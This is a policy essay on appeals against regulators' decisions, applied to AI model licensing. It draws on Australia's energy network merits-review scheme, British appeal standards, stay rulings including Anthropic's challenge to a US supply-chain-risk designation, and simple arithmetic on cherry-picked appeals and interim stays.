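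A developer's trade secrets need not cause much difficulty if the only other party is the regulator, which has probably seen them already. They cause more difficulty when a rival joins the case. British tribunals often use a confidentiality ring, which lets the rival's outside lawyers and experts read the secret material but not show it to their client. This would usually be enough for a dispute about test results, since the experts are the ones who need to read the results.

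National security is harder. If the Attorney-General certifies that disclosing something would prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations, the tribunal can read it but must not show it to the parties. Imagine an intelligence report that a hostile state has copied the model and removed its filters. The developer could lose because of this report without ever being able to point out that the stolen model was a different version. (For some other kinds of secret, such as most ordinary claims of public interest, a judge or deputy president of the tribunal may decide to show the parties the material.)

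Closed evidence also makes the decision less useful to everyone else. The tribunal cannot publish restricted information in its reasons, so other developers might learn that a model failed without learning why.

### Which version of the model counts

By the time of a hearing, the developer may have updated the model several times. The version the tribunal should judge depends, as in *Shi*, on the wording of the statute. If the question is about present risk, the tribunal should judge the version the developer would release now, but if the question is whether the developer broke a rule in March, it should judge the March version.

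The tribunal can judge the March version only if that version still exists. A law that allows appeals should therefore require the developer to keep the model, its filters, its settings and the test logs. Otherwise, the developer could overwrite the old version in a routine update, and the tribunal would have nothing to test.

The advantage of judging the current version is that a developer can fix the problem during the appeal and win because its model is now safer. But the tribunal could then have to assess a version that the regulator has never tested. The tribunal should usually choose one version, send the decision back so that the regulator can test it, and refuse to consider further updates unless they change the result. Otherwise a developer that updates its model every month could prolong the case indefinitely.

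The tribunal should also set the date of its new decision carefully, because Australian law normally backdates a substituted decision to the date of the original. If a developer was refused in January, improved its filters in May and won in August, its permission would cover four months when only the old filters existed. The tribunal can order a different date, and here it should choose one no earlier than the day the new filters were working.

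## How companies can exploit a right of appeal

A company chooses whether to appeal, which parts of a decision to attack, and what evidence to bring. It can gain from these choices even if every document it submits is accurate. The best evidence comes from Australia, where electricity and gas networks could appeal against price decisions between 2008 and 2017. Nobody has comparable data about AI regulators, so the lessons for AI here rest on analogy.

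### Appeals over Australian energy prices

Most companies that run power lines and gas pipelines are monopolies, so the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) limits what they can charge. About every five years, it adds up a network's expected costs, such as maintenance, tax and a return on capital for investors, and sets the total revenue the network may collect. The return on capital can be up to two-thirds of that revenue. If a network's assets are worth A$10 billion, raising the allowed return by half a percentage point brings in an extra A$50 million a year, or A$250 million over five years.

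From 2008, a network company could appeal such a decision to the Australian Competition Tribunal. Ministers chose limited merits review because they wanted to correct serious mistakes without the cost of a full rehearing. An appellant had to show a material error of fact, several factual errors that were material together, an incorrect use of discretion, or a decision that was unreasonable in all the circumstances. The tribunal worked mainly from the material the regulator had.

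Networks appealed against almost every major price decision, although ministers had expected these limits to keep appeals down. The Regulatory Policy Institute describes a surge in appeals that consistently left charges unchanged or raised them. CUAC, a consumer group, knew of no review that had reduced a network's revenue. Parliament of Australia's *Issues raised in evidence*, a Senate committee report, records that the regulator later counted more than thirty appeals, all but one of which resulted in increases.

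### What the networks won and what they asked for

Politicians and campaigners have often mixed up the money that networks won with the money they sought.

| Amount | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About A$3.5 billion | 2008–2013 | Extra revenue that networks won |
| About A$7.2–7.3 billion | Appeals after the 2013 reforms | Extra revenue that networks asked for |
| A$6.5 billion | 2008–2017 | The energy minister's estimate of the cost to consumers |

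The regulator supplied the A$3.5 billion figure. The government's explanatory memorandum to the *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Abolition of Limited Merits Review) Bill 2017* (Parliament of Australia, 2017) gives the amount sought as about A$7.3 billion. The final outcomes of those appeals were still unknown in 2017.

It is unclear how the government calculated the A$6.5 billion figure, according to *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Abolition of Limited Merits Review) Bill 2017* (Power, 2017), a guide to the bill for members of parliament. The figure happens to equal the A$3.5 billion already won plus about A$3 billion that the minister, Josh Frydenberg, expected a May 2017 court ruling to cost customers in New South Wales. If the government added those two amounts, the figure included money that networks had not yet received.

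Even the A$3.5 billion does not measure harm. If the regulator had originally allowed too little, the networks deserved some of it.

### Why narrow grounds encouraged appeals

In 2012 energy ministers asked three people to review the scheme: George Yarrow, a British economist, Michael Egan, a former treasurer of New South Wales, and John Tamblyn, a former chair of the body that writes Australia's energy market rules. Their *Review of the Limited Merits Review Regime* (2012) concluded that the scheme was not really reviewing the merits. The tribunal looked only at the components that networks had chosen to dispute, and not at the total revenue, which was what mattered to customers.

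The networks' experts argued that the tribunal could already conduct a broader review if the regulator asked. Ray Finkelstein, a former president of the tribunal, disagreed. He told the panel that the regulator could not raise new grounds and that the tribunal could reconsider a decision only as far as the existing grounds required. The government's acting solicitor general also advised that the law did not allow a broader review.

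This let networks cherry-pick. A price decision contains many estimates, and some of the errors in them help the network while others hurt it. The network appeals only against the errors that hurt it, and the tribunal cannot consider the rest. If the two kinds of error had roughly cancelled out, correcting only one kind biases the decision in the network's favour.

The panel found the scheme vulnerable to this bias but could not conclude that a significant bias had arisen, partly because the tribunal had never assessed the overall decisions.

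### The arithmetic of correcting only some errors

Suppose a price decision is the sum of 20 findings. Each has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A positive error gives the network too much money and a negative one too little. The variances of independent errors add, so the total error has a mean of 0 and a variance of 20. The decision's mean squared error, the average of the squared total error, is therefore also 20.

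The network now appeals against every finding that hurts it, and the tribunal corrects them all. This removes about ten errors, and all the remaining ones favour the network. With the negative errors replaced by zero, the average error per finding is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the total shifts by about 8 in the network's favour. The variance falls to about 6.8 because fewer errors remain. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the average shift, or about 70. The overall decision is now much less accurate, even though the tribunal decided every point correctly.

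| What the tribunal corrects | Average shift towards the network | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 |
| Ten findings chosen at random | 0 | 10 |
| All findings that hurt the network | 8 | 70 |
| 60% of findings that hurt the network | 4.8 | 36 |
| 60% of all findings | 0 | 8 |

A tribunal would make the decision slightly more accurate if it corrected fewer than about a sixth of the errors that hurt the network. If it corrected more, the bias would outweigh the benefit of removing errors.

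The result also depends on the regulator being unbiased. Suppose the errors average 0.4 against the network, so the total starts 8 too low. The mean squared error is then 84, and correcting only the errors that hurt the network cuts it to about 25. One-sided appeals can therefore improve the decisions of a regulator that is consistently too harsh. Much of the later argument in Australia was about whether the AER was such a regulator.

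### How far a safety decision resembles a price decision

A safety decision based on many test results can go wrong in the same way. In the invented licensing case, the regulator counted nine break-ins and its guideline allows five. Suppose it wrongly counted four and missed four others, so its total was right. The developer appeals only against the four wrongly counted break-ins and wins. The count falls to five, which the guideline allows, so the refusal no longer has a basis, although the model broke into nine networks.

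The main difference is that a network gains money from every successful correction, while a developer gains only if the result crosses a threshold. If the regulator had counted 20 break-ins, removing four would not change the decision. Cherry-picking therefore matters most for models close to the threshold. It also works less well if one serious failure is enough for a refusal, because the developer then has to overturn every serious failure.

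Errors in AI tests are also less likely to be independent of each other. If the regulator's engineers are bad at getting the model to use its abilities, they will probably underestimate those abilities on all 40 networks. The developer then has few unfavourable errors to pick from, but a reviewer who looks only at the developer's complaints will never discover the underestimate.

In a later submission for the Regulatory Policy Institute, the panel's members found no substantive evidence that the Australian tribunal had struggled with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had broken competition law. The problems arose where many outcomes were possible. Whether a developer released a model without permission is a yes-or-no question. Whether a model is safe enough is harder to treat that way, despite its yes-or-no form, because the answer may combine dozens of judgments and the regulator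 can often choose conditions or a delay instead of a refusal.

Narrow grounds of appeal can also hurt companies. A regulator's habits may push many judgments slightly in the same direction, even though none is unreasonable by itself. If twenty findings each lean 0.3 towards caution, they add up to an error of 6, yet the developer might not be able to point to any finding that was clearly wrong.

### The panel's remedy and the 2013 reforms

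Yarrow's panel considered leaving networks with only judicial review, but rejected the idea because the regulator had wide discretion. It wanted freer merits review, with no "no-go areas" for the reviewer. The only ground of appeal would be that a materially preferable decision might exist, judged by the long-term interests of consumers.

Under this proposal, the reviewer would start from the regulator's record and check parts of the decision by sampling, as an auditor does, rather than rehear the whole case. The panel doubted that a judge-led tribunal could work this way, so it recommended a new administrative body that would investigate for itself instead of deciding between opposing lawyers' arguments.

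Ministers accepted only part of this. The Standing Council on Energy and Resources' *Limited Merits Review of Decision-Making in the Electricity and Gas Regulatory Frameworks* (2013) kept the existing tribunal, because officials thought there was too little evidence for a new body and feared new risks and costs. An appellant still had to prove an error, but also had to show that correcting it, along with any connected parts of the decision, would lead to a materially preferable outcome for consumers in the long term.

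The reforms also required the tribunal to consult consumers and stopped networks from passing the cost of appeals on to customers. Until then, customers could end up paying for appeals that raised their bills.

Appeals became less common, but companies still appealed against 12 of the AER's next 20 electricity and gas decisions. In February 2016 the tribunal told the regulator to redo parts of its decisions on networks in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, covering operating costs, debt and tax. The regulator challenged this in the Federal Court and won only on tax. The regulator said afterwards that the court had left the tribunal with broad scope, despite the 2013 limits.

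The prospect of an appeal also affected the original decisions. AER officers told the Senate inquiry that network businesses had prepared their material for the tribunal and had said the regulator was not their audience. An AI regulator could face the same problem if lawyers wrote a developer's safety case mainly to win a later appeal.

Networks could also repeat each other's appeals. The consultancy Frontier Economics pointed out in its submission to the Senate, *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Abolition of Limited Merits Review) Bill 2017* (2017), that the AER decides prices for groups of networks in sequence. A later group might appeal on the same issue before the tribunal had ruled on the earlier case, just to keep its options open. Frontier Economics proposed letting the tribunal put the later appeals on hold. This would also work when several AI developers challenge the same test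 method.

### The argument over abolition

By December 2016 federal and state energy ministers agreed that the scheme was failing, but they could not agree to end it. They planned instead to narrow the grounds for review, raise the financial thresholds, tighten the deadlines and conduct reviews on paper. Frydenberg blamed New South Wales and Queensland, which owned network assets, for blocking change. In June 2017 the federal government announced that it would act alone, and Parliament abolished the scheme later that year.

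The government relied partly on the Administrative Review Council's 1999 guide, under which decisions made after extensive public inquiries may be unsuitable for merits review. The 2012 panel had cited the same guide, but as a reason to create a different kind of reviewer.

The network companies opposed abolishing the scheme, but the Energy Networks Association (2016) had already accepted that it should not continue unchanged. Paul Italiano, chief executive of the network company TransGrid, told the Senate inquiry that networks could exploit some elements of the scheme commercially. He wanted it reformed rather than abolished because he saw an appeal as a safety valve against a very powerful regulator.

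Frontier Economics made the most forceful case against abolition. It had also written *Options for enhancing the Australian Limited Merits Review regime* (2016) for the networks' association, with the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. It argued that an appeal could succeed only by correcting an error and producing a better result for consumers, so the only effect of abolition would be to let bad decisions stand. It predicted that networks would then invest too little, for fear of not recovering their costs, and that the energy supply would become less reliable.

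The argument about errors holds only if the tribunal could tell whether the whole decision had improved. The 2013 law required it to check this, but its target was three months, whereas the regulator had 15 months to assess an electricity network's proposal. The argument about investment is plausible, though Bruce Mountain, an energy economist, told the inquiry that a poor appeal system could itself make investors less certain.

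Frontier Economics also cited the government's count of 52 appeals, of which the regulator lost 31, and noted that nearly all the errors had set networks' revenues too low. A regulator with no bias against networks would have had a similar record. Networks do not appeal against errors that give them too much money, so the tribunal rarely had a chance to find any.

Consumer bodies supported abolition in 2017. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), a non-profit legal centre in Sydney, wanted Parliament to pass the bill "without hesitation". A year earlier both PIAC and Energy Consumers Australia, a national consumer body, had leaned towards reform, partly because it was too early to judge the 2013 changes. Unions mostly opposed abolition. The Electrical Trades Union credited the tribunal's 2016 rulings with saving about 2,000 maintenance jobs.

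### After abolition

The regulator told the Senate inquiry that some networks were engaging more with their customers, and that its three decisions in 2017 had led to only one appeal, which the company dropped before a hearing. But three decisions are too few to prove much, and they came while abolition was already under discussion.

A separate reform in 2018 made the regulator's method for setting the rate of return binding on all networks. The networks' association had estimated that settling the method once could eliminate up to three-quarters of appeals. Any fall in disputes after 2018 therefore cannot be credited to abolition alone.

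Networks could still seek judicial review, and many people expected them to do so more often. TransGrid predicted greater use of the courts, and PIAC expected regular challenges. Power thought court cases might increase but still be less common than merits appeals had been, because judicial review is more limited. The government gave the AER another A$67.4 million, partly to resist legal challenges.

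More judicial review would have had mixed effects on consumers. A network that wins in court does not automatically get more revenue, because the regulator then decides again. But consumer groups find it harder to get into court than the tribunal, so the remaining disputes could become more one-sided.

### Britain's argument about "one-way bets"

In June 2013 the British government proposed narrowing appeals against regulators. A minister worried that communications companies sometimes saw an appeal as a "one-way bet", in which they might gain something and had little to lose. The government also reasoned that companies have more incentive to appeal when the reviewer can examine a decision more widely.

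The former panel members told it that the Australian evidence suggested the exact opposite. The Regulatory Policy Institute submission points out that companies had appealed against seven of nine British telecoms price controls, where the reviewer could consider only the alleged errors. Appeals were much rarer in other regulated industries, where reviewers had more freedom. Across all the regulators in the consultation, companies had appealed against well under 10% of decisions.

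This comparison is suggestive, but the industries differ in other ways. Australian appeals also increased when limited merits review was introduced, not when a wider right was narrowed, so the increase fits the government's theory too. Later events in Britain gave the panel some support. Britain moved energy price appeals to an error-based system in 2011, and in 2021 every company covered by the new price controls for electricity transmission and gas networks appealed.

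The two theories are easier to reconcile if what matters is whether an appellant can end up worse off. A wide review attracts appeals if the company can only gain, but it should deter weak ones if the reviewer might also find errors that favoured the company.

In its reply to the consultation, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, whose own powers were at stake, opposed changing the standard of review. The government eventually narrowed telecoms appeals but kept merits appeals in competition cases. In February 2019 Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the Competition and Markets Authority, proposed a narrower standard for appeals against the authority's findings of anti-competitive conduct. The government decided in 2022 to keep full merits review for those findings.

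Parliament compromised on appeals by the largest technology companies. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition Appeal Tribunal applies judicial review principles to most of the Competition and Markets Authority's decisions about these companies, but hears appeals against fines on the merits. A company can therefore contest the size of a fine without reopening the authority's whole analysis of the market.

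### When only refusals reach the tribunal

A tribunal that always examines the whole decision can still make things worse if only one side appeals. Suppose 100 developers each ask to release a model, and 20 of the models are unsafe. The regulator judges each model correctly 80% of the time, so it blocks 16 of the 80 safe models and approves four of the 20 unsafe ones. Every refused developer appeals, but nobody can appeal against an approval. The tribunal is also right 80% of the time, independently of the regulator.

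The tribunal hears 32 appeals, 16 about safe models and 16 about unsafe ones. On average, it releases 12.8 of the safe models, so 3.2 remain blocked, but it also releases 3.2 of the unsafe ones. This raises the number of unsafe models on the market from 4 to 7.2.

| Which decisions go to the tribunal | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 |
| All refusals | 3.2 | 7.2 |
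| All approvals | 28.8 | 0.8 |
| All decisions | 16 | 4 |
| All refusals, plus eight approvals (four safe, four unsafe) | 4 | 4 |

When only refusals can be appealed, the total number of mistakes falls from 20 to 10.4, which is an improvement if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But these appeals release four safe models for each extra unsafe one, so they do more harm than good if releasing an unsafe model is more than four times as bad as blocking a safe one. That is probably the case if an unsafe model could cause a billion-dollar cyberattack.

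Sending every decision to the tribunal would not help. If the tribunal ignores the regulator's opinion, the final error rate is the tribunal's own, after twice the work. The best result in the table comes from outsiders who challenge only a few approvals and choose them well. In that row, half of the approvals they challenge are mistakes, and they find every unsafe model. Real outsiders would rarely do so well, but even if they found only two of the four unsafe models, the number released would fall from 7.2 to 5.6.

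The original refusal is still relevant after a successful appeal. Of the 16 models that the tribunal releases, 3.2 (20%) are unsafe, compared with about 6% of those that the regulator approved immediately. The regulator could therefore reasonably monitor models released on appeal more closely.

These figures apply only if the regulator and the tribunal make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same flawed test, the tribunal will often repeat the regulator's errors, so appeals will correct fewer wrong decisions and overturn fewer right ones.

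### What it cost a consumer group to appeal

In Australian energy, the imbalance was mostly practical. The law let any affected or interested person apply for review, but for years almost only the networks did. PIAC became the first consumer organisation to take part in a review when it challenged the regulator's 2015 decisions on electricity networks in New South Wales. The networks wanted more revenue, while PIAC argued for larger price cuts.

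Public Interest Advocacy Centre's *Submission to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee* (2017) puts the cost to itself and Energy Consumers Australia at about A$500,000, of which A$300,000 went on direct costs such as barristers and A$200,000 on internal costs. Networks NSW spent about A$90 million, or 180 times as much. (The comparison probably understates the gap, because only the consumer groups' figure includes the later Federal Court case.)

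This was still a sensible investment for the networks. A company that spends A$90 million on an appeal worth A$1 billion needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even. PIAC could not justify spending on an appeal in the same way, because any savings would have gone to millions of customers.

The tribunal's 2016 decisions were the first with full participation by consumer groups, according to the Energy Networks Association's *The important role of regulatory appeals*. The decisions did not produce the larger price cuts PIAC wanted. After the Federal Court mostly upheld the tribunal in 2017, PIAC expected bills to rise.

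The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC) could appeal only because it had standing, funding from Energy Consumers Australia, and the benefit of 2013 rules that protected consumer groups from having to pay the other side's costs. Even then, small groups lacked staff who could analyse the regulator's methods. PIAC says that a group may need specialist lawyers, economists and engineers to understand one price decision.

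Abolition removed some of this support. The main judicial review statute requires an applicant to be a "person aggrieved", a test public interest groups have found hard to meet. PIAC had been able to intervene in the Federal Court only because it had already been a party before the tribunal. It asked Parliament to guarantee standing and costs protection for consumer groups in court. The Senate committee supported the idea but recommended passing the bill without waiting for those changes.

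An outside group that wanted to challenge the approval of an AI model would need at least as much help, plus access to the developer's test results. Governments could fund such challenges through a levy on applications. If 100 developers each paid $50,000, the levy would raise $5 million a year. That is small compared with the value of one frontier model, but it could pay for several serious challenges.

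Large customers or rivals might be able to pay for their own appeals. In 2015 British Gas, an energy supplier, appealed against Britain's price controls for electricity networks because it thought they were too generous to the network companies, and it won in part. Rivals can be useful opponents because they understand the technology, but they have a reason to attack even a safe model. A tribunal should therefore require evidence of a safety problem before it lets a competitor reopen an approval.

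### Remedies

The most direct remedy for cherry-picking is to make the tribunal review the whole decision. In the licensing case, it could ask an expert to check some of the 31 networks that the regulator recorded as secure. If four of those records are wrong, a random sample of ten has an 81% chance of including at least one of them. Finding one would justify checking the rest. Checking these records is much easier than reconsidering every cost of an electricity network, so the panel's idea may suit some AI decisions better than the energy decisions it was meant for.

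Whole-decision review works only if the tribunal has the staff and time to do it. The 2013 reforms told the Australian tribunal to consider connected issues but did not give it the investigative body that the panel had wanted. An AI law that copied the reforms' wording without funding the expertise would probably get a similar result.

A cross-appeal lets another party point out errors that helped the appellant. In the earlier arithmetic, correcting most of the errors that hurt the network, and none that helped it, made the decision less accurate. Correcting errors of both kinds made it more accurate. The regulator is the obvious party to bring a cross-appeal, but it may not want to admit that its decision was wrong, or may not notice the errors, so the law should let other parties raise them too.

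The threat of a cross-appeal deters weak appeals only if the appellant has something to lose. A developer that received a conditional permission or a modest fine might hesitate if the tribunal could impose stricter conditions, withdraw the permission or increase the fine. But a developer that was refused outright cannot do much worse. For refusals, cross-appeals can make the tribunal's decision more accurate, but they will do little to reduce the number of appeals.

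Costs rules are also limited as a deterrent. Stopping networks from charging customers for their appeals was sensible, but it did not prevent most of the appeals. If releasing a model is worth $500 million to a developer, $10 million in legal fees is worth spending if the chance of winning is above 2%. Making the developer pay the regulator's costs as well might raise that threshold to 4%, but the same bill would bankrupt many charities.

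A rule that the loser pays would therefore deter public interest groups more than rich companies. A better rule would make a developer that loses pay the regulator's reasonable costs, and make a public interest group pay only if its case was frivolous. This would not deter a rich company with a weak case, but the regulator could at least afford to contest the appeal.

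## What happens while an appeal runs

An appeal can be worth bringing for the delay alone. Suppose a regulator orders a developer to withdraw a model that earns it $40 million a month, and the appeal takes six months. If the appeal suspends the order, the developer earns $240 million in the meantime even if its case is hopeless, and the public remains exposed to any harm the order was meant to prevent. If the order stays in force, the developer loses the $240 million even if the regulator was wrong.

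Legal systems differ on whether a decision stays in force during an appeal. Under Australia's *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024*, it does unless the tribunal orders otherwise. Under British data protection law, a company that appeals against an enforcement notice generally need not comply until the appeal ends, unless the Information Commissioner has marked the notice as urgent. An appeal to the European Chemicals Agency's board also suspends the decision automatically, but many of those decisions only require a company to supply more test data.

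Payment of a fine can safely wait until the appeal ends, because the developer can pay it later with interest. Automatically suspending every order to withdraw a model would be much riskier, and would give developers a reason to appeal every order and drag out the case.

Even an order that stays in force may not achieve much if the regulator needs a court to enforce it. In April 2024 Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X Corp to remove footage of a terrorist attack. X blocked the footage in Australia but would not remove it worldwide, and applied for merits review. The Federal Court of Australia granted the regulator a temporary injunction, but three weeks later refused to extend it (*eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, 2024).

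### How tribunals decide on a stay

The Australian tribunal can grant a stay if this is desirable "for the purpose of ensuring the effectiveness of the review". It must consider the interests of anyone the review may affect, and it can attach conditions. Moray & Agnew's *Solving the GAP* explains how the tribunal's internal appeals panel applies the same wording. The applicant must first show that the appeal would be less effective without a stay, usually because the harm would be irreversible. The panel then weighs that harm against the harm a stay would do to the other side.

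The Federal Court of Australia's *Wiseway Logistics Pty Ltd v Secretary, Department of Home Affairs* (2024) describes how this worked for a company that checked air cargo under a security licence. The department refused to renew the licence, and Wiseway asked the tribunal to keep it in force during the review. The tribunal thought Wiseway had some prospect of winning and accepted that the company might permanently lose customers. But Wiseway seemed to have a long history of breaking the security rules, and its plans to improve did not persuade the tribunal that the risk to the public was acceptable.

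The tribunal refused the stay on 7 February 2024, hours before the licence expired. A Federal Court judge kept the licence in force that night so that Wiseway could challenge the refusal, but the company lost that challenge on 26 April. Wiseway therefore kept its licence for 11 weeks after the tribunal had decided that letting it do so was too risky.

A Western Australian tribunal did the opposite and stayed five workplace safety notices, about matters such as conveyor guards and forklift loads. The Western Australian Industrial Relations Commission's *Work Health and Safety Tribunal grants stay order* explains that complying before the appeal was decided could have made the appeal pointless. The regulator had also agreed to the stay, which must have made the decision easier.

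A stay may not help a developer that has never had permission. Wiseway had an existing licence that the court could preserve, but suspending a refusal to approve a new model would probably leave the model unapproved. The UK Competition Appeal Tribunal can go further and temporarily grant any remedy that it could grant at the end of the case. A tribunal with that power could let the developer release the model during the appeal.

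When an applicant asks the British tribunal to suspend a decision during an appeal, the tribunal considers how urgent the request is, how refusing it would affect the applicant, how granting it would affect competition, and whether the applicant has offered to compensate others if it loses. Monckton Chambers' *The first interim relief application under new CAT Rules* (2017) describes a request by Flynn Pharma, which sold the epilepsy drug phenytoin. The competition authority had ordered Flynn and its supplier, Pfizer, to cut their prices after the drug's annual cost to the National Health Service rose from about £2 million to £50 million in a year. The tribunal refused to suspend the order.

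### Anthropic's request for a stay

The clearest example of an AI company requesting a stay comes from judicial review in the United States. On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company had refused to let his department use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The department cancelled Anthropic's contracts and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic asked a federal appeals court in Washington to suspend the designation.

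On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to stay the Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk". Its order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), lists four considerations: the strength of the applicant's case, irreparable harm to the applicant, harm to the government, and the public interest. The judges did not assess the strength of Anthropic's case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost money from the government, but they gave more weight to the danger of a court managing the military's AI suppliers during a war.

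The court agreed to speed up the case and set oral argument for 19 May. It ruled two to one for the government on 25 September, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. By then the department had probably done most of what Anthropic wanted to prevent, since it had ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. If that period began in early March, it ended about three weeks before the ruling.

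Anthropic did better in California, where it challenged a parallel designation under a different statute. On the day of the Washington refusal, a California judge's order was still blocking plans for a wider government ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In October, an appeals court blocked Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nude images while xAI challenges it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That challenge is to a state law rather than a regulator's order.

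### A rule for balancing the losses

Most of these factors fit into one rule. A tribunal should suspend an order when

*p × D > (1 − p) × H*

where *p* is the chance that the appeal succeeds, *D* is what the developer loses by waiting, and *H* is the public's expected loss from having the model available during the appeal, if the regulator was right.

In the opening example, *D* is $240 million. Suppose six months of use would carry a 2% chance of a $5 billion cyberattack, so *H* is $100 million. If the appeal has a 40% chance of success, the left side is $96 million and the right side is $60 million, so the tribunal should suspend the order. If the chance is 25%, the two sides are $60 million and $75 million, so the order should stay in force. The break-even chance is *H* / (*D* + *H*), or about 29%.

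No tribunal will know these numbers precisely, but the rule helps show which of them matter. If the public's loss is nine times the developer's, an appeal needs more than a 90% chance of success to justify a stay. The judges in Washington could therefore reasonably skip assessing the strength of Anthropic's case if they thought the losses were that unequal, but not if they thought them similar.

The rule also assumes that a successful appeal means the model was safe. But a developer might win because the regulator failed to consult it, and the model could still be dangerous. When that is likely, the tribunal should count the public's possible loss even if it expects the appeal to succeed.

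Conditions can be better than either extreme. In the example with a 25% chance of success, suppose the tribunal lets the developer serve only vetted customers and requires it to monitor their use. The developer keeps 60% of its earnings, and the risk to the public falls by 80%.

| Order during the appeal | Developer's expected loss | Public's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal stays in force | $60 million | $0 | $60 million |
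| Full suspension | $0 | $75 million | $75 million |
| Suspension with conditions | $24 million | $15 million | $39 million |

### Harm that nobody can undo

These figures hold only if the developer can switch the model off when it loses the appeal. It can't do that once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. People can download the weights within hours, and a ruling six months later cannot get them back.

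If the published model stays dangerous for five years instead of six months, the public's expected loss rises tenfold, to $1 billion, and the appeal needs about an 81% chance of success to justify a stay. Five years may be an overestimate if defences improve quickly, but the monthly risk may be higher than before, because outsiders with a copy of the model can remove its filters.

When both sides' losses build up steadily, halving the length of the appeal halves both and leaves the break-even chance at 29%. Publishing weights can't be undone, so a faster appeal reduces only the developer's loss from waiting. If the tribunal could rule in one month, that loss would be $40 million and the break-even chance would rise to 96%. The tribunal should therefore almost always keep the weights private and hear the case quickly.

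Developers can suffer irreversible harm too. A small company might go bankrupt before the hearing, and an order to destroy a model would make a successful appeal nearly worthless. The tribunal could suspend the destruction but keep the model off the market. Similarly, Australia's *Administrative Review Tribunal (Miscellaneous Measures) Act 2025* appears to delay the publication of certain damaging information about a company's non-compliance until the review is over.

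### Appeals are slower than model releases

Wiseway waited eight weeks just for a decision on its stay. An AI developer can release several models in that time. Google released its fourth in seven weeks on 18 November 2026, as the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

Friend (2020), in *Are competition appeals taking too long?*, calculated that companies' appeals against findings that they had broken British competition law took 12 months on average, ranging from just under five months to 24. The original investigations averaged 29 months. Friend is a competition lawyer and was defending full merits review. The Regulatory Policy Institute gives a 2013 average of six months for the tribunal that hears these appeals, probably for a wider mix of cases.

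| Proceeding | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Wiseway's stay request | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's expedited case, from designation to ruling | Almost 7 months |
| Average UK competition appeal, to 2020 | 12 months |
| Bunnings' merits review | 14 months |
| Clearview's challenge in British Columbia, from order to appeal ruling | Over 4 years |

At its recent pace, Google would make more than 20 releases during a 12-month appeal. If the parties disagree only about whether one model may go on sale, the ruling will often come too late to matter to either of them. The developer may also find it quicker to apply for permission for its next model, because the Australian regulator can change a decision under review only if the parties and the tribunal consent, or if the tribunal sends the decision back.

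A ruling on an old model still matters if the developer faces a fine, because the fine is for what the developer did at the time. An appeal can also set a precedent, but only if the parties pursue it to a ruling. X's review of the order about the attack footage ended in October 2024 with orders that both sides had agreed, so it gave no guidance to the next company in X's position. eSafety said it preferred to await a review of the legislation rather than test the disputed point of law in that case. Digital Policy Alert notes that by then the commissioner saw no remaining news value in the footage.

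Later models may also use the same safeguards, so if the tribunal finds that a filter is easy to remove, the regulator can rely on that finding when it assesses the next model behind the same filter. Findings about what a model can do are a better guide to the least a more capable successor could do than to the most. If the old model broke into nine of 40 test networks, a more capable successor with the same safeguards would probably break into at least nine. But the successor to a model that broke into only two might still break into ten.

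### Substitution or remittal

A tribunal that finds a mistake must decide whether to make the new decision itself (substitution) or send it back to the regulator (remittal). Remittal leaves the decision with the body that has the most specialist expertise, as the Regulatory Policy Institute notes, but it can add considerable delay. Suppose an appeal takes six months. With substitution, hearing evidence about suitable conditions might add a month, for a total of seven. If remittal gives the regulator three months to decide again, and one in three of its new decisions leads to another six-month appeal, the average total is 11 months.

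The phenytoin case took much longer. In 2018, sixteen months after Flynn and Pfizer appealed, the tribunal set aside the finding that their prices were unlawfully high and sent the matter back. The competition authority first appealed against that ruling, then made a new decision against the companies in 2022, which they also appealed. In November 2024, nearly eight years after the first decision, the tribunal found errors in the second decision too, but this time it substituted its own finding that the companies had broken the law.

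A tribunal needs to know more to substitute its own decision than to remit the case to the regulator. It can remit a refusal if it finds that the regulator tested a model badly, but to replace the refusal with a conditional permission, it has to choose safeguards that will work and that the regulator can enforce. Substitution therefore suits fines and cases where the evidence leaves one sensible answer, while remittal suits cases that need new tests.

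The effect of remittal on each side also depends on the original order. If the tribunal sets aside a refusal, the model remains unapproved while the regulator reconsiders, but if it sets aside a withdrawal order, the model may go straight back on sale. Hall & Wilcox's *Decision-making powers in the Administrative Review Tribunal* points out that the Australian tribunal can delay when its decision takes effect. It could use that power to keep a potentially dangerous model off the market until the regulator decides again.

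### Faster appeals, and what they can miss

A statutory deadline is the simplest way to speed up appeals, but tribunals do not always meet one. The Australian energy tribunal could extend its three-month target, and in February 2016 it ruled on price decisions that the regulator had made the previous April. Shorter hearings might not help much. Friend found that hearings in British competition appeals averaged about six days, a tiny part of the 12 months. In Anthropic's case, the court scheduled argument within six weeks of refusing the stay, then took more than four months to rule.

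Deadlines may be more useful for the regulator, which is often the slower of the two. In Australia, if a regulator misses a statutory deadline for a decision, the law can treat the delay as a refusal and let the applicant go to the tribunal. With a similar rule, an AI regulator could not block a model indefinitely by never deciding.

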